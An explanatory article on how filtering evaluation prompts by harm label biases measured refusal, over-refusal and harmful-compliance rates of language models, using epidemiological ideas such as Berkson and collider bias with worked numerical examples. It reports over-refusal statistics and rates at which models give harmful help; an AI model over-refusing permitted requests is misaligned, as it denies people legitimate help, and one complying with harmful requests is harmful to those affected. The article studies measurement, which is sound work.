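# How filtering prompts by harm label distorts estimated refusal and compliance rates

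## What refusal and compliance rates measure, and for which prompts

A refusal rate is the share of prompts (the inputs a user or program sends) that a language model declines to answer. A compliance rate is the share for which it does what the prompt asks. Developers and outside testers publish both rates as measures of safety, because a model should refuse to help with a poisoning but should answer a question about a chemistry exam. An evaluator usually runs the model on one set of prompts labeled "harmful" and another labeled "benign", then counts how often it refuses or complies in each set. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets, and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions.

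Prompts enter a set filtered by harm label because an annotator, a vote or a classifier gave them a label, and often because someone thought they would make a good test, so the set is not a sample of what people type. Statisticians call this selection. The refusal or compliance rate on the selected prompts may be accurate and still be far from the rate over the target population, which is the full set of prompts someone wants to make a claim about, such as one month of a chatbot's traffic. Epidemiologists have long had the same problem in studies of selected patients, and much of their vocabulary applies here, including "collider", a variable through which selection can create associations that don't exist in the population.

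### What counts as harmful, and what counts as a refusal

Calculating a refusal or compliance rate for harmful or harmless prompts requires judging each prompt and each response. A prompt is truly harmful if a careful expert applying a stated policy would judge that complying with it breaks that policy. Evaluators rarely have that expert judgment, so they rely on a harm label, which is the recorded verdict of an annotator, a vote or a classifier, and can be wrong. The label also depends on the policy. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a study of why models refuse harmless tasks, treats requests to translate or rephrase a text as benign however offensive the text is, so it counts any refusal of them as a mistake. Under a policy that forbids the model to reproduce hateful material in any language, some of the same prompts would be labeled harmful.

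A judge, who may be a person or another model, labels each response. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave their judges three labels: refusal, safe compliance (a helpful answer that does no harm) and unsafe compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) sets out rules for responses that are hard to classify. A disclaimer followed by the dangerous instructions counts as compliance, and so does fiction that contains them. An answer that stays on topic but leaves out the usable specifics counts as refusal. If the model responds to a harmless but incomplete prompt by asking for the missing text, the response is labeled "ambiguous" and counts in the denominator of the rate but not the numerator, which lowers the rate.

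Other evaluators separate refusal from compliance differently. The rubric of OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look unsafe, includes indirect refusals, in which the model offers alternative suggestions without answering the question. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts these together with flat refusals, whereas a judge using Al Hasan and Biswas's three labels might well call some of them safe compliance. Two judges from different model families, both using the OR-Bench rubric, agreed on 95.2% of the responses, excluding those the second judge declined to grade. For refusals, at least, the choice of rubric may matter more than how consistently judges apply it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, criticize standard evaluations for often scoring a clarifying question as a refusal. Their six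 categories also cover bounded safe help and responses that treat commands inside a quoted text as data.

### Refusal as a diagnostic test

Refusal resembles the result of a medical test, with harmfulness as the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a diagnostic accuracy study as one in which investigators apply the test under study (the index test) and an established reference standard to members of a specific population, then compare the results. Here the prompts are the patients, the model's decision whether to refuse is the index test, and the harm label is the reference standard.

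Sensitivity is then the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and specificity is the share of benign prompts that it answers. One minus specificity is the over-refusal rate. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which the model gives the harmful help requested. It equals one minus sensitivity only if the model gives that help whenever it doesn't refuse. If the model sometimes responds safely without refusing, for example by giving the general chemistry but leaving out the recipe, its harmful compliance rate is lower than one minus sensitivity.

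Gupta and Tanwisuth extend the comparison using signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures separately how well a detector distinguishes two kinds of thing and how readily it reports a detection. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. Discriminability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse. They ran 13 models under system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, and varied what those prompts told the model to prioritize. The criterion averaged 0.302 under instructions to refuse and 0.553 under instructions to answer directly, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Discriminability changed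 less, and not in a consistent direction. (The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mostly on the ten open-weight models.) A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts by rewriting a few lines of instructions, but this will usually raise its refusal rate on benign prompts too.

### Five rates that are easy to confuse

Refusal and compliance rates can be calculated from four counts. Let *a* be the number of harmful prompts the model refuses, *b* the number of benign prompts it refuses, *c* the number of harmful prompts on which it gives the harmful help, and *d* the number of benign prompts it answers. For simplicity, assume every response falls into one of these four groups.

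- Refusal rate over all traffic: (a + b) / (a + b + c + d)
- Harmful compliance rate: c / (a + c)
- Over-refusal rate: b / (b + d)
- Harmful completions per 100,000 prompts: 100,000 × c / (a + b + c + d)
- Share of refusals that are wrong: b / (a + b)

The refusal rate over all traffic is the easiest to obtain, since it needs no harm labels, but it is the hardest to interpret because it falls both when the model stops refusing benign prompts and when it starts helping with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas measured benign refusals and harmful compliance separately in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while the figures for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata-7B had high rates of both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

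Rates measured over all of a product's traffic have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced fallbacks, in which a biology question makes the system switch to a less capable model, by about 85% across the company's products. Fallbacks are not refusals, but this figure also covers all traffic. Anthropic presents the update as a reduction in false positives, and that may explain much of the drop, but the 85% figure alone doesn't show whether true positives fell too.

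The harmful compliance rate has only harmful prompts in its denominator, so it stays the same whether harmful prompts are one in ten of the traffic or one in ten thousand. Estimating how much harmful material a deployed model produces requires the fourth rate, which is the harmful compliance rate times the prevalence (the share of prompts that are harmful) times 100,000. Yu and colleagues recommend a similar calculation, multiplying one minus the refusal rate by the prevalence of that kind of prompt in real use. As an illustration, they combine Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the benchmark AIR 2024 with prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts, which make up 0.05% of queries, giving about 1 unrefused prompt per 100,000 queries. For hate and toxicity, a refusal rate of 95.1% and a prevalence of 0.14% give about 7.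 Sexual content has a somewhat lower refusal rate, 84.8%, but a much higher prevalence, 5.93%, which gives about 900. The paper prints the equivalent of 120 for sexual content, and of 1,150 for violence and extremism, where the formula gives about 150, so those two figures need to be recomputed before use.

The share of refusals that are wrong is the number of refused benign prompts divided by all refusals, whereas the over-refusal rate divides the same number by all benign prompts. In medical terms, this share is one minus the positive predictive value, the probability that someone with a positive test has the disease. It matters to anyone who acts on refusals, for instance by warning or suspending the users who trigger them. Like harmful completions per 100,000, it depends on the prevalence of harmful prompts. Pavlou and colleagues point out that a study that recruits sick and healthy people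 separately cannot measure predictive values directly, because the investigator has set the ratio of sick to healthy. An evaluator who collects 500 harmful prompts and 500 benign ones has also set the ratio, and so cannot measure the share of wrong refusals directly.

### Estimates and estimands

Each of the five formulas must be computed over a population, which is often unstated in published figures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the problems this causes for the attack success rate, the share of attack goals in a test set that a judge deems met. It begins with the example of a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the treatment works better is about a wider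 group of patients, most of whom were not in the trial. The observed 65% is an estimate, and the quantity it is meant to estimate, the exact survival rate in the wider group, is the estimand. Comparing two treatments, or two models, means comparing their estimands, using the estimates as evidence.

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand of an attack success rate using a probabilistic threat model with three parts. The success criterion *s* determines which responses count as undesirable for a given prompt. It is an "oracle" in the sense that an expert could in principle apply it to every response, but nobody running the test has direct access to it. The goal distribution *D* specifies which harmful prompts occur and how often. The conditions *C* specify what attackers know, what resources they have, and what they may do. The estimand is the probability of success under *s* when prompts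 come from *D* and the attack respects *C*. The actual test uses a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of prompts in place of *D*, and either can be a poor substitute. For example, they note that one widely used list of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

Two figures are comparable if their estimands are comparable, a condition called conceptual coherence, and if each figure is a valid measurement of its estimand. Researchers violate the first condition when they compare success in a single attempt with success in the best of several hundred attempts, just as they would if they compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

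The framework was built for attacks, but it doesn't require harmful prompts, so it also applies to over-refusal when *D* is a distribution over benign prompts. The measured rate can depend heavily on that distribution. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench, 4.22% in XSTest (a benchmark that pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure) and 2.80% in BOLD, whose prompts come from Wikipedia. The largest rate is about four times the smallest, but the three don't contradict each other, because an over-refusal rate is defined only for a particular population of prompts.

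Measured rates also depend on the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the response did not facilitate the requested harm, for 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt of the consumer site claude.ai. The corresponding harmful compliance rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, so the same model complied about eleven times as often without the system prompt.

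The same numbers also depend on the success criterion. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Many responses like this discouraged drug use but still failed because they included procedural detail. A laxer criterion would have produced a higher harmless response rate for the same responses.

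### A worked population

The figures below are invented. They describe a target population of 100,000 prompts, such as a slice of one chatbot's traffic, and assume that we know each prompt's true harmfulness and that the model either refuses or does what the prompt asks. The population has four strata, which are groups of prompts that share recorded features. Plainly harmful prompts ask outright for something like a nerve agent recipe. Subtly harmful prompts hide a harmful purpose in ordinary language, as when someone posing as a worried relative asks how to read another adult's messages unnoticed. Benign but alarming prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a process that won't die?", and the remaining prompts are ordinary.

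| Stratum | Prompts | Refusal rate | Refusals | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 500 | 98% | 490 | 10 |
| Subtly harmful | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 900 |
| Benign, alarming in wording | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 2,400 |
| Ordinary | 95,000 | 0.2% | 190 | 94,810 |

Of the 100,000 prompts, 2,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 2%. The model refuses 1,090 of the harmful prompts and helps with 910, so its harmful compliance rate is 45.5%. It refuses 790 of the 98,000 benign prompts, an over-refusal rate of 0.81%. Of its 1,880 total refusals, 790 (42%) are wrong.

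Suppose an evaluator builds a test set from this population by taking 500 plainly harmful prompts and 500 benign ones with alarming wording. This choice is reasonable because annotators will agree on the harmful half, and testing the model on plainly harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, would reveal little. If the model behaves on these prompts as it does in the population, it helps with 10 of the harmful ones and refuses 100 of the benign ones.

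| Rate | Population | Curated set |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate over all prompts | 1.88% | 59% |
| Harmful compliance rate | 45.5% | 2% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0.81% | 20% |
| Harmful completions per 100,000 prompts | 910 | 1,000 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 42% | 17% |

The curated set understates harmful compliance by a factor of more than twenty and overstates over-refusal by a factor of about twenty-five, even though every label in it is correct, the judge makes no mistakes, and there is no sampling noise. Someone reading the right-hand column would conclude that the model is safe and rather overcautious. In the population it is permissive, complying with nearly half of the prompts it should refuse and rarely refusing harmless ones. The same difference appears in signal detection terms. Discriminability is similar in the two columns, about 2.5 in the population and 2.9 in the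 curated set, but the criterion changes sign, from +1.15 to −0.61.

These gaps come from the mix of easy and hard cases within each class, which epidemiologists call a spectrum effect. Pavlou and colleagues describe how it usually arises in medicine. Studies that recruit patients and controls separately tend to get the "sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy", and so overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. The curated set selects clear cases only for its harmful prompts, where sensitivity rises from 54.5% to 98%. For its benign prompts, it selects those that look most harmful, and specificity drops from 99.2% to 80%.

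The columns nearly agree in one row, 1,000 harmful completions against 910, but only because two errors almost cancel. The curated set has 25 times the true share of harmful prompts, and its compliance rate is about 1/23 of the true rate. An evaluator who corrected only the first error, by multiplying the measured 2% compliance rate by the true 2% prevalence, would estimate 40 harmful completions per 100,000 prompts instead of the true 910. The same partial correction would put the share of refusals that are wrong at 91%, when the true share is 42% and the uncorrected estimate was 17%. Yu and colleagues' formula can produce this error whenever the prompts in a benchmark category are easier to recognise than prompts of that category in real traffic.

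Real test sets are similar to this one but more varied. Anthropic's benign set consists of requests on sensitive subjects that are appropriate to answer, and the company reports over-refusal rates on it of 0% without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai. If ordinary prompts are easier still, as seems likely, the rate over all benign traffic would be no higher. The rate over harmful traffic cannot be bounded this way, because it depends on how many of the harmful requests are harder to recognise than those in the test set. OpenAI says in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, some from production traffic and some from people deliberately trying to break the model. This comparison is useful, but it covers hard prompts and does not give a rate for all of production.

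A curated set can put models in the wrong order as well as give the wrong absolute rates, so using it to rank them needs a separate justification. Suppose a second model, tested on the worked population, refuses 95% of the plainly harmful prompts and 70% of the subtly harmful ones. On the curated set its harmful compliance rate is 5%, worse than the first model's 2%. Over the population it helps with 25 plainly harmful prompts and 450 subtly harmful ones, or 475 out of 2,000. That is about 24%, roughly half the first model's rate. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents' scores, noting that success on the tasks that happened to be in the test and success over a stated population of tasks are different estimands, and that a ranking under one may not hold under the other.

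## Tracing how each prompt entered the evaluation set

The size of the bias from filtering an evaluation set depends on the criterion used to filter it. Two evaluators may each finish with 500 correctly labeled harmful prompts, one by drawing them at random and the other by keeping only those that another model refused. The two sets might look much alike, but only the random one gives an unbiased estimate of the harmful compliance rate. Readers need to know how the prompts were selected to tell the sets apart, and epidemiologists have a standard way of recording this kind of selection.

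### Drawing a selection diagram

*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses causal diagrams in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct causal effect. The diagram must include every common cause of any two of its variables, and no variable may cause itself, even indirectly. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another. A box around a node means that the study covers only one value of that variable. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) points out that a diagram represents a theory, and that researchers with different assumptions may draw different diagrams for the same question.

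A basic diagram for an evaluation set has five nodes: wording (here, whether the prompt sounds alarming), true harmfulness, harm label, refusal and inclusion. A box around inclusion indicates that the evaluator sees only the included prompts.

| Arrow | Assumption |
|---|---|
| True harmfulness → wording | People who want harmful help tend to phrase requests differently |
| True harmfulness → harm label | Annotators detect some of the real harm |
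| Wording → harm label | Annotators also react to alarming words |
| True harmfulness → refusal | The model detects some harm from the rest of the prompt |
| Wording → refusal | The model also reacts to alarming words |
| Harm label → inclusion | The evaluator keeps prompts according to their label |

The user's aim affects both how harmful the request is and how it is worded, so a fuller diagram would include a node for it. There is no arrow from harm label to refusal because the model is never given the label. That assumption fails if the developer trained the model on the same labeled set.

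Hernán and colleagues list three structures that make two variables associated. One variable may cause the other. They may share a cause, as when smoking leads people both to carry matches and to get lung cancer. Or they may share an effect, which makes them associated only when the study holds that effect fixed. Their example is a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, since something else must have caused their disease. Heart disease is a collider here, meaning a shared effect, and restricting the study to people who take a drug prescribed for it produces a similar association. A larger sample reduces chance associations but not these structural ones.

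### Berkson's hospital patients

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) gives the classic case. Some doctors at the time were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes because they believed that gall bladder disease and diabetes were related. Berkson imagined a population in which 1% have diabetes, 3% have gall bladder inflammation, and neither condition affects the chance of the other. People with either condition are more likely to be in the hospital.

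Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* recalculates a simplified version with a million people. The chance of appearing in the hospital sample is 1% for people with neither condition, 5% for people with one, and just under 10% for people with both. In the population, 3% of diabetics have gall bladder disease, and so do 3% of everyone else. In the hospital sample, 5.7% of diabetics have it, compared with 13.4% of everyone else, so diabetes appears to protect against it. Patients without diabetes must have had some other reason to be admitted, and gall bladder disease is often that reason.

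The distortion has a simple formula. The odds ratio for two conditions is the odds of having one among people who have the other, divided by the odds among people who don't. Let s₁₁ be the chance that the sample includes a person with both conditions, s₀₀ the chance for a person with neither, and s₁₀ and s₀₁ the chances for people with only one. Then:

odds ratio in the sample = odds ratio in the population × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

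In Downey's example, the multiplier is 0.0975 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.39. The population odds ratio is 1, so the hospital odds ratio is also 0.39.

The multiplier can also exceed 1. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) reports household interviews with 2,784 people, of whom 257 had been in the hospital in the previous six months. The odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement was 1.06 in the whole sample and 4.06 among the hospitalized. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, it fell from 1.89 to 0.37. The hospital figures are imprecise, since only five hospitalized people had both conditions in the first pair and only one had both in the second, but the data show how selection can create or reverse an association.

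The same thing can happen with prompts. In an invented set of 1,000 prompts, harmful intent and alarming wording each occur in 10% of prompts, independently. The model refuses every prompt with alarming wording and answers the rest. An evaluator keeps only the prompts with at least one of the two properties, reasoning that the others are too easy to be informative.

| Prompts | Number | Refused | Kept by the evaluator |
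|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Benign, alarming wording | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Benign, plain wording | 810 | 0 | 0 |

In the population, the model refuses 10 of 100 harmful prompts and 90 of 900 benign ones. Both rates are 10%, so refusal is unrelated to harm. In the kept set, the model still refuses 10 of 100 harmful prompts, but it refuses all 90 benign ones, so harmful intent appears to make refusal much less likely. The harmful rate is correct because the filter kept every harmful prompt, and only the benign rate is wrong. A looser filter would reduce the error. If the evaluator also kept one in ten of the 810 excluded benign prompts, the benign refusal rate would be 90 out of 171, or 53%.

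Epidemiologists disagree about how large such biases usually are. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) simulated studies that recruited about 500,000 people from a population of nine million in which a genetic score and an outcome were unrelated. Recruitment depended on the outcome and on a trait that the score predicted. In one scenario with fairly strong selection, the 95% confidence interval contained the true value, zero, in only 45 of 100 runs. The bias was tiny, with an average coefficient of −0.003, but the intervals often excluded zero because the sample was so large.

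*Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) explains what makes the bias larger when selection depends on both the exposure and another variable that affects the outcome. The upper limit on the bias is the product of two terms, one for exposed subjects and one for unexposed. Each term is ab / (a + b − 1), where *a* is the risk ratio between the other variable and selection, and *b* is the risk ratio between that variable and the outcome. If all four risk ratios are 4, the observed risk ratio can be up to 5.2 times the true one. If either link is absent in both groups, there is no bias.

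Prompt filters can be far stronger than that. In the worked population, the model refuses alarming benign prompts 100 times as often as ordinary ones. If a filter also keeps them 100 times as often, the benign term alone is 100 × 100 / 199, or about 50. So evaluators have less reason than most epidemiologists to expect selection bias to be small.

### False associations and limited generalization

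*Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) describes two types of selection bias distinguished by Lu and colleagues. Type 1 bias is the difference between the estimated effect and the true effect in the selected sample, and it can arise from selecting on a collider. Type 2 bias is the difference between the true effect in the selected sample and the true effect in the population, and it can arise when selection favors cases in which the effect is unusually large or small.

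Claims about what causes a refusal are open to type 1 bias. In the Berkson example, harmful intent has no effect on refusal even among the 190 kept prompts, because the model would have responded in exactly the same way if the people who wrote them had used the same words but meant no harm. Someone who saw only those prompts might still infer that harmful intent makes the model less likely to refuse.

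Comparisons between models on a fixed set of prompts are usually safe from type 1 bias. Hernán and colleagues note that volunteer bias cannot occur in a trial that assigns treatments at random after people agree to take part, since the treatment can't have affected who joined. An evaluator who fixes the prompts before running two models on all of them is in a similar position. The measured difference is right for those prompts, apart from sampling noise and judging errors, but it may still be wrong for the population, which is type 2 bias. A curated set can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

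That protection disappears if a model's responses affect which prompts stay in. Mathur and Shpitser give the example of a company that tests a program to reduce sick days among its current employees, when the program also affects who stays with the company. The employees it would have if everyone joined the program are a different group from those it would have if nobody did. They call the comparison between these groups the net treatment difference, and it isn't generally a causal effect. The same problem arises when two developers each discard the responses their judge could not grade, because part of the difference between their published rates may come from having discarded different prompts.

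Such losses are easy to overlook because they happen after the evaluator has chosen the prompts. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* distinguishes a study sample that doesn't represent the target population from an analyzed sample that doesn't represent the study sample. An evaluation can have both problems, in which case its selection diagram should have a boxed node for each step.

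### When selected data can give a population rate

Let X be a prompt's true harmfulness, Y whether the model refuses it, and S whether it was included in the evaluation set (S = 1 if it was). The evaluator wants P(Y | X), the refusal rate among harmful or benign prompts in the population, but observes only P(Y | X, S = 1), the rate among included prompts. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves that P(Y | X) can be recovered from the selected data alone if and only if inclusion and refusal are independent given true harmfulness.

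A reader can check this in a diagram by following every path between refusal and inclusion, ignoring arrow direction. Holding true harmfulness fixed blocks any path through it, unless it is a collider on that path. A collider blocks a path by itself, as long as the analysis doesn't hold it or any of its effects fixed. In the five-node diagram, one path runs from refusal back to wording, then forward to harm label and inclusion. Nothing blocks this path, so the condition fails.

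When it fails, no statistical method can recover the rate without further data or assumptions, however many prompts the evaluator collects. The proof constructs two situations with identical selected data but different population rates. For example, suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful prompts, and the evaluation set includes 30% of those it refuses and 10% of those it answers. The refusal rate in the set will be 75%. A model that refuses 75% of harmful prompts would produce the same result on a random sample of them.

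External data can sometimes solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator records features C of each selected prompt, such as whether its wording is alarming, and also knows how common those features are among harmful and benign prompts in the population. If inclusion and refusal are independent given X and C together, Bareinboim and colleagues show that:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, C = c, S = 1) × P(C = c | X)

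where the sum runs over the values *c* of C. The refusal rate for each kind of prompt comes from the filtered set, and the mix of kinds comes from the population.

In the Berkson example with the looser filter, the benign refusal rate is 100% for alarming prompts and 0% for plain ones. Since 10% of benign prompts in the population are alarming, the formula gives 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0% = 10%, which is correct. With the original filter, the set contains no plain benign prompts, so their refusal rate is unknown and the overall benign rate could be anything from 10% to 100%. The original filter violates overlap, the condition that every kind of prompt in the target population has some chance of entering the set. Hernán and colleagues' main method for correcting selection bias, which weights each selected subject by the inverse of its chance of selection, also needs overlap. They add that researchers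 can never be sure they have recorded all the features that matter.

### Five selection routes

Prompts can enter an evaluation set by several routes, which differ in the variable that determines inclusion. The table shows the rates each route would produce, on average, in the worked example of 100,000 prompts.

| Inclusion depends on | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random sample) | 45.5% | 0.81% |
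| True harmfulness | 45.5% | 0.81% |
| Harm label | 31% | 0.69% |
| The tested model's verdict on harm | 8.5% | 0.09% |
| Another model's refusal | 34% | 15% |
| The tested model's own refusal | 1.6% | 30% |

Suppose experts correctly classify every prompt and the evaluator randomly draws 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign ones. Among prompts with the same true harmfulness, inclusion then doesn't depend on whether the model refuses, so the sample gives unbiased estimates of the harmful compliance and over-refusal rates. It distorts figures that depend on the prevalence of harmful prompts. The overall refusal rate rises from 1.88% to about 28%, the share of refusals that are wrong falls from 42% to 1.5%, and harmful completions per 100,000 prompts are greatly overstated. To correct these figures, the evaluator needs only the true prevalence.

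**Harm label.** Annotators react to some of the same wording as the model, so the harmful prompts they label correctly also tend to be easier for the model to refuse. In the table, annotators are assumed to label as harmful all the plainly harmful prompts, a third of the subtly harmful ones and a fifth of the alarming benign ones. The table counts only correctly labeled prompts, to separate selection from labeling error. The harmful compliance rate is too low because two thirds of the subtly harmful prompts are missing. The over-refusal rate is also too low because a fifth of the alarming benign prompts are missing. Keeping only prompts on which all annotators agree would probably make both errors worse. If the evaluator looks for benign prompts that seem unsafe, as in OR-Bench, over-refusal is overstated.

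A random draw within each label preserves the refusal rate among prompts *with that label*. This may be the right rate to estimate when studying a moderation queue, but it differs from the rate among truly harmful prompts. Estimating that second rate requires knowing the mix of plain and subtle cases in the population, which experts can estimate by reviewing a random sample that includes prompts labeled benign. Here a quarter of the harmful prompts are plain and three quarters are subtle, so the corrected compliance rate is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 60% = 45.5%.

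An evaluator may ask a panel of models whether each prompt is harmful, then test the same models on the prompts whose labels the panel confirms. A model that fails to recognise a harmful prompt is likely both to vote that it is benign and to answer it, so the vote removes many of the prompts on which that model would have failed. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a single model chooses its own test set, keeping the harmful prompts it judges harmful and the benign prompts it judges benign. Of the prompts it would refuse, it judges 90% harmful, and of those it would answer, it judges 90% benign. Its measured rates of answering harmful prompts and refusing benign ones both come out far too low. They measure how consistently the model acts on its own judgments, not how often it errs on the full set of prompts.

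Having a panel of models vote on which prompts are harmful reduces this problem but can still distort rankings. Suppose four models each recognise half of all harmful prompts, independently, and refuse exactly the ones they recognise. Three of them vote, and the evaluator keeps the prompts that at least two consider harmful. Each voting model then complies with 25% of the kept prompts and the fourth with 50%, although the true compliance rate is 50% for all four. An evaluator who saved the individual votes and the rejected prompts can rebuild the set without a panel member's vote before scoring that member. This removes the advantage the member gained by voting, but wording that influences all the models may still bias every rate, and correcting that requires expert labels on a random sample.

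A filter may keep prompts that another model refused, perhaps because the refusals suggest that the prompts are good tests. Models tend to refuse many of the same prompts, so the tested model will refuse more often on this set, making harmful compliance look too low and over-refusal too high. The table assumes that the two models have the same refusal rate in each stratum and that their refusals are independent within a stratum. If the evaluator instead keeps harmful prompts that the other model *answered*, such as attacks that have already worked, the bias reverses and the tested model's estimated harmful compliance rate rises to 59%.

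The evaluation set shows how often the tested model refuses prompts that the other model refused. To estimate the refusal rate for the population, the evaluator can run the other model on a random sample of harmful and benign prompts and use its refusals as the feature C. The set must also contain some prompts that the other model answered. Without them there is no overlap, and the evaluator can only give a range for the population rate.

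**The tested model's own refusals.** If an evaluator keeps only the harmful prompts that the model answered, the compliance rate is 100% by construction, and if the evaluator keeps only those it refused, the rate is 0%. Neither figure gives any information about the population rate. The selection is milder if the evaluator draws 500 refused and 500 answered prompts at random from a log and has experts classify them. In the worked population, about 290 of the refused prompts would be harmful but only about 5 of the answered ones, so the harmful compliance rate in the sample would be 1.6%. Over-refusal would be about 30% because refused prompts are heavily overrepresented. Oversampling answered prompts would shift both rates in the opposite direction.

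This sample preserves the share of refusals that are wrong, since 210 of the 500 refused prompts are benign, or 42%. To correct the other rates, the evaluator needs only the overall refusal rate, which can be calculated from the log without harm labels. Harmful prompts make up 58% of the 1.88% of prompts that the model refused, or 1.09% of all traffic, and 0.93% of the 98.12% that it answered, or 0.91% of all traffic. The compliance rate on harmful prompts is therefore 0.91 / (1.09 + 0.91) = 45.5%. This estimate would be very imprecise, because it depends on finding about five harmful prompts among the 500 answered.

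### Why the odds ratio can survive when the rates do not

Medical researchers often sample on the outcome deliberately. In a case-control study, they recruit people with a disease and a comparison group without it, then ask about past exposures. This distorts the estimated risk of disease but can preserve the odds ratio, and the sample of 500 refused and 500 answered prompts shows why.

In the worked population, the odds of refusal are 1,090 to 910 for harmful prompts and 790 to 97,210 for benign ones, an odds ratio of about 147. Sampling multiplies both refused counts by 500/1,880 and both answered counts by 500/98,120. These factors cancel in the odds ratio, so it is the same in the sample. In the earlier formula, the multiplier (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁) equals 1. The multiplier is 1 whenever the chance of inclusion is one number that depends only on harmfulness times another that depends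 only on refusal, so sampling on true harmfulness also preserves the odds ratio. In the Berkson example the multiplier is zero, because the filter excluded every benign prompt that the model answered. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, use causal diagrams to work out which selection processes allow the odds ratio to be recovered from the sample.

An odds ratio measures how strongly refusal is associated with harm, but not how often a model complies. The odds ratio of 147 fits both the true rates in the worked population (45.5% harmful compliance and 0.81% over-refusal) and the rates in the sample drawn by refusal (1.6% and 30%). A developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know which pair was right.

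Even the odds ratio is wrong if the comparison group is badly chosen. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of whether estrogen causes heart attacks that uses too many women with hip fractures as controls. Estrogen protects against fractures, so these controls are less likely than other women to have taken it, and estrogen appears to cause heart attacks even if it has no effect. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* gives a real example from studies of malaria and salmonella infection in children. Malaria appeared to protect against salmonella when the controls were uninfected (odds ratio 0.4), but appeared to be a risk factor when they had other bacterial infections (odds ratio 1.9).

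Choosing harmful or benign prompts by their wording can cause even larger changes. For the same model in the worked population, comparing plainly harmful prompts with a random sample of benign ones gives an odds ratio of about 6,000, while comparing subtly harmful prompts with benign ones that sound alarming gives 2.7.

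## Checking the harm label and the response judge for error

The examples so far include only correctly labeled prompts. Evaluators rarely know which labels are wrong, so they score mislabeled prompts too. The judge also introduces errors when classifying responses.

### How label errors mix the two rates

Suppose annotators apply the harm label to 95% of the plainly harmful prompts in the worked example's population, 30% of the subtly harmful ones, 25% of the benign but alarming ones, and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Suppose also that within each stratum, the label is unrelated to whether the model refuses.

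| Stratum | Labeled harmful | Answered | Labeled benign | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 475 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Subtly harmful | 450 | 270 | 1,050 | 420 |
| Benign, alarming in wording | 750 | 600 | 2,250 | 450 |
| Ordinary | 95 | 95 | 94,905 | 190 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1,770 | 974 | 98,230 | 1,084 |

Of the 1,770 prompts labeled harmful, only 925 (52%) are actually harmful, even though 98.1% of all labels are correct. Benign prompts outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so mislabeling fewer than 1% of them is enough to make up almost half of the prompts labeled harmful. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of harm labels because an annotator who called every prompt benign would be right 98% of the time.

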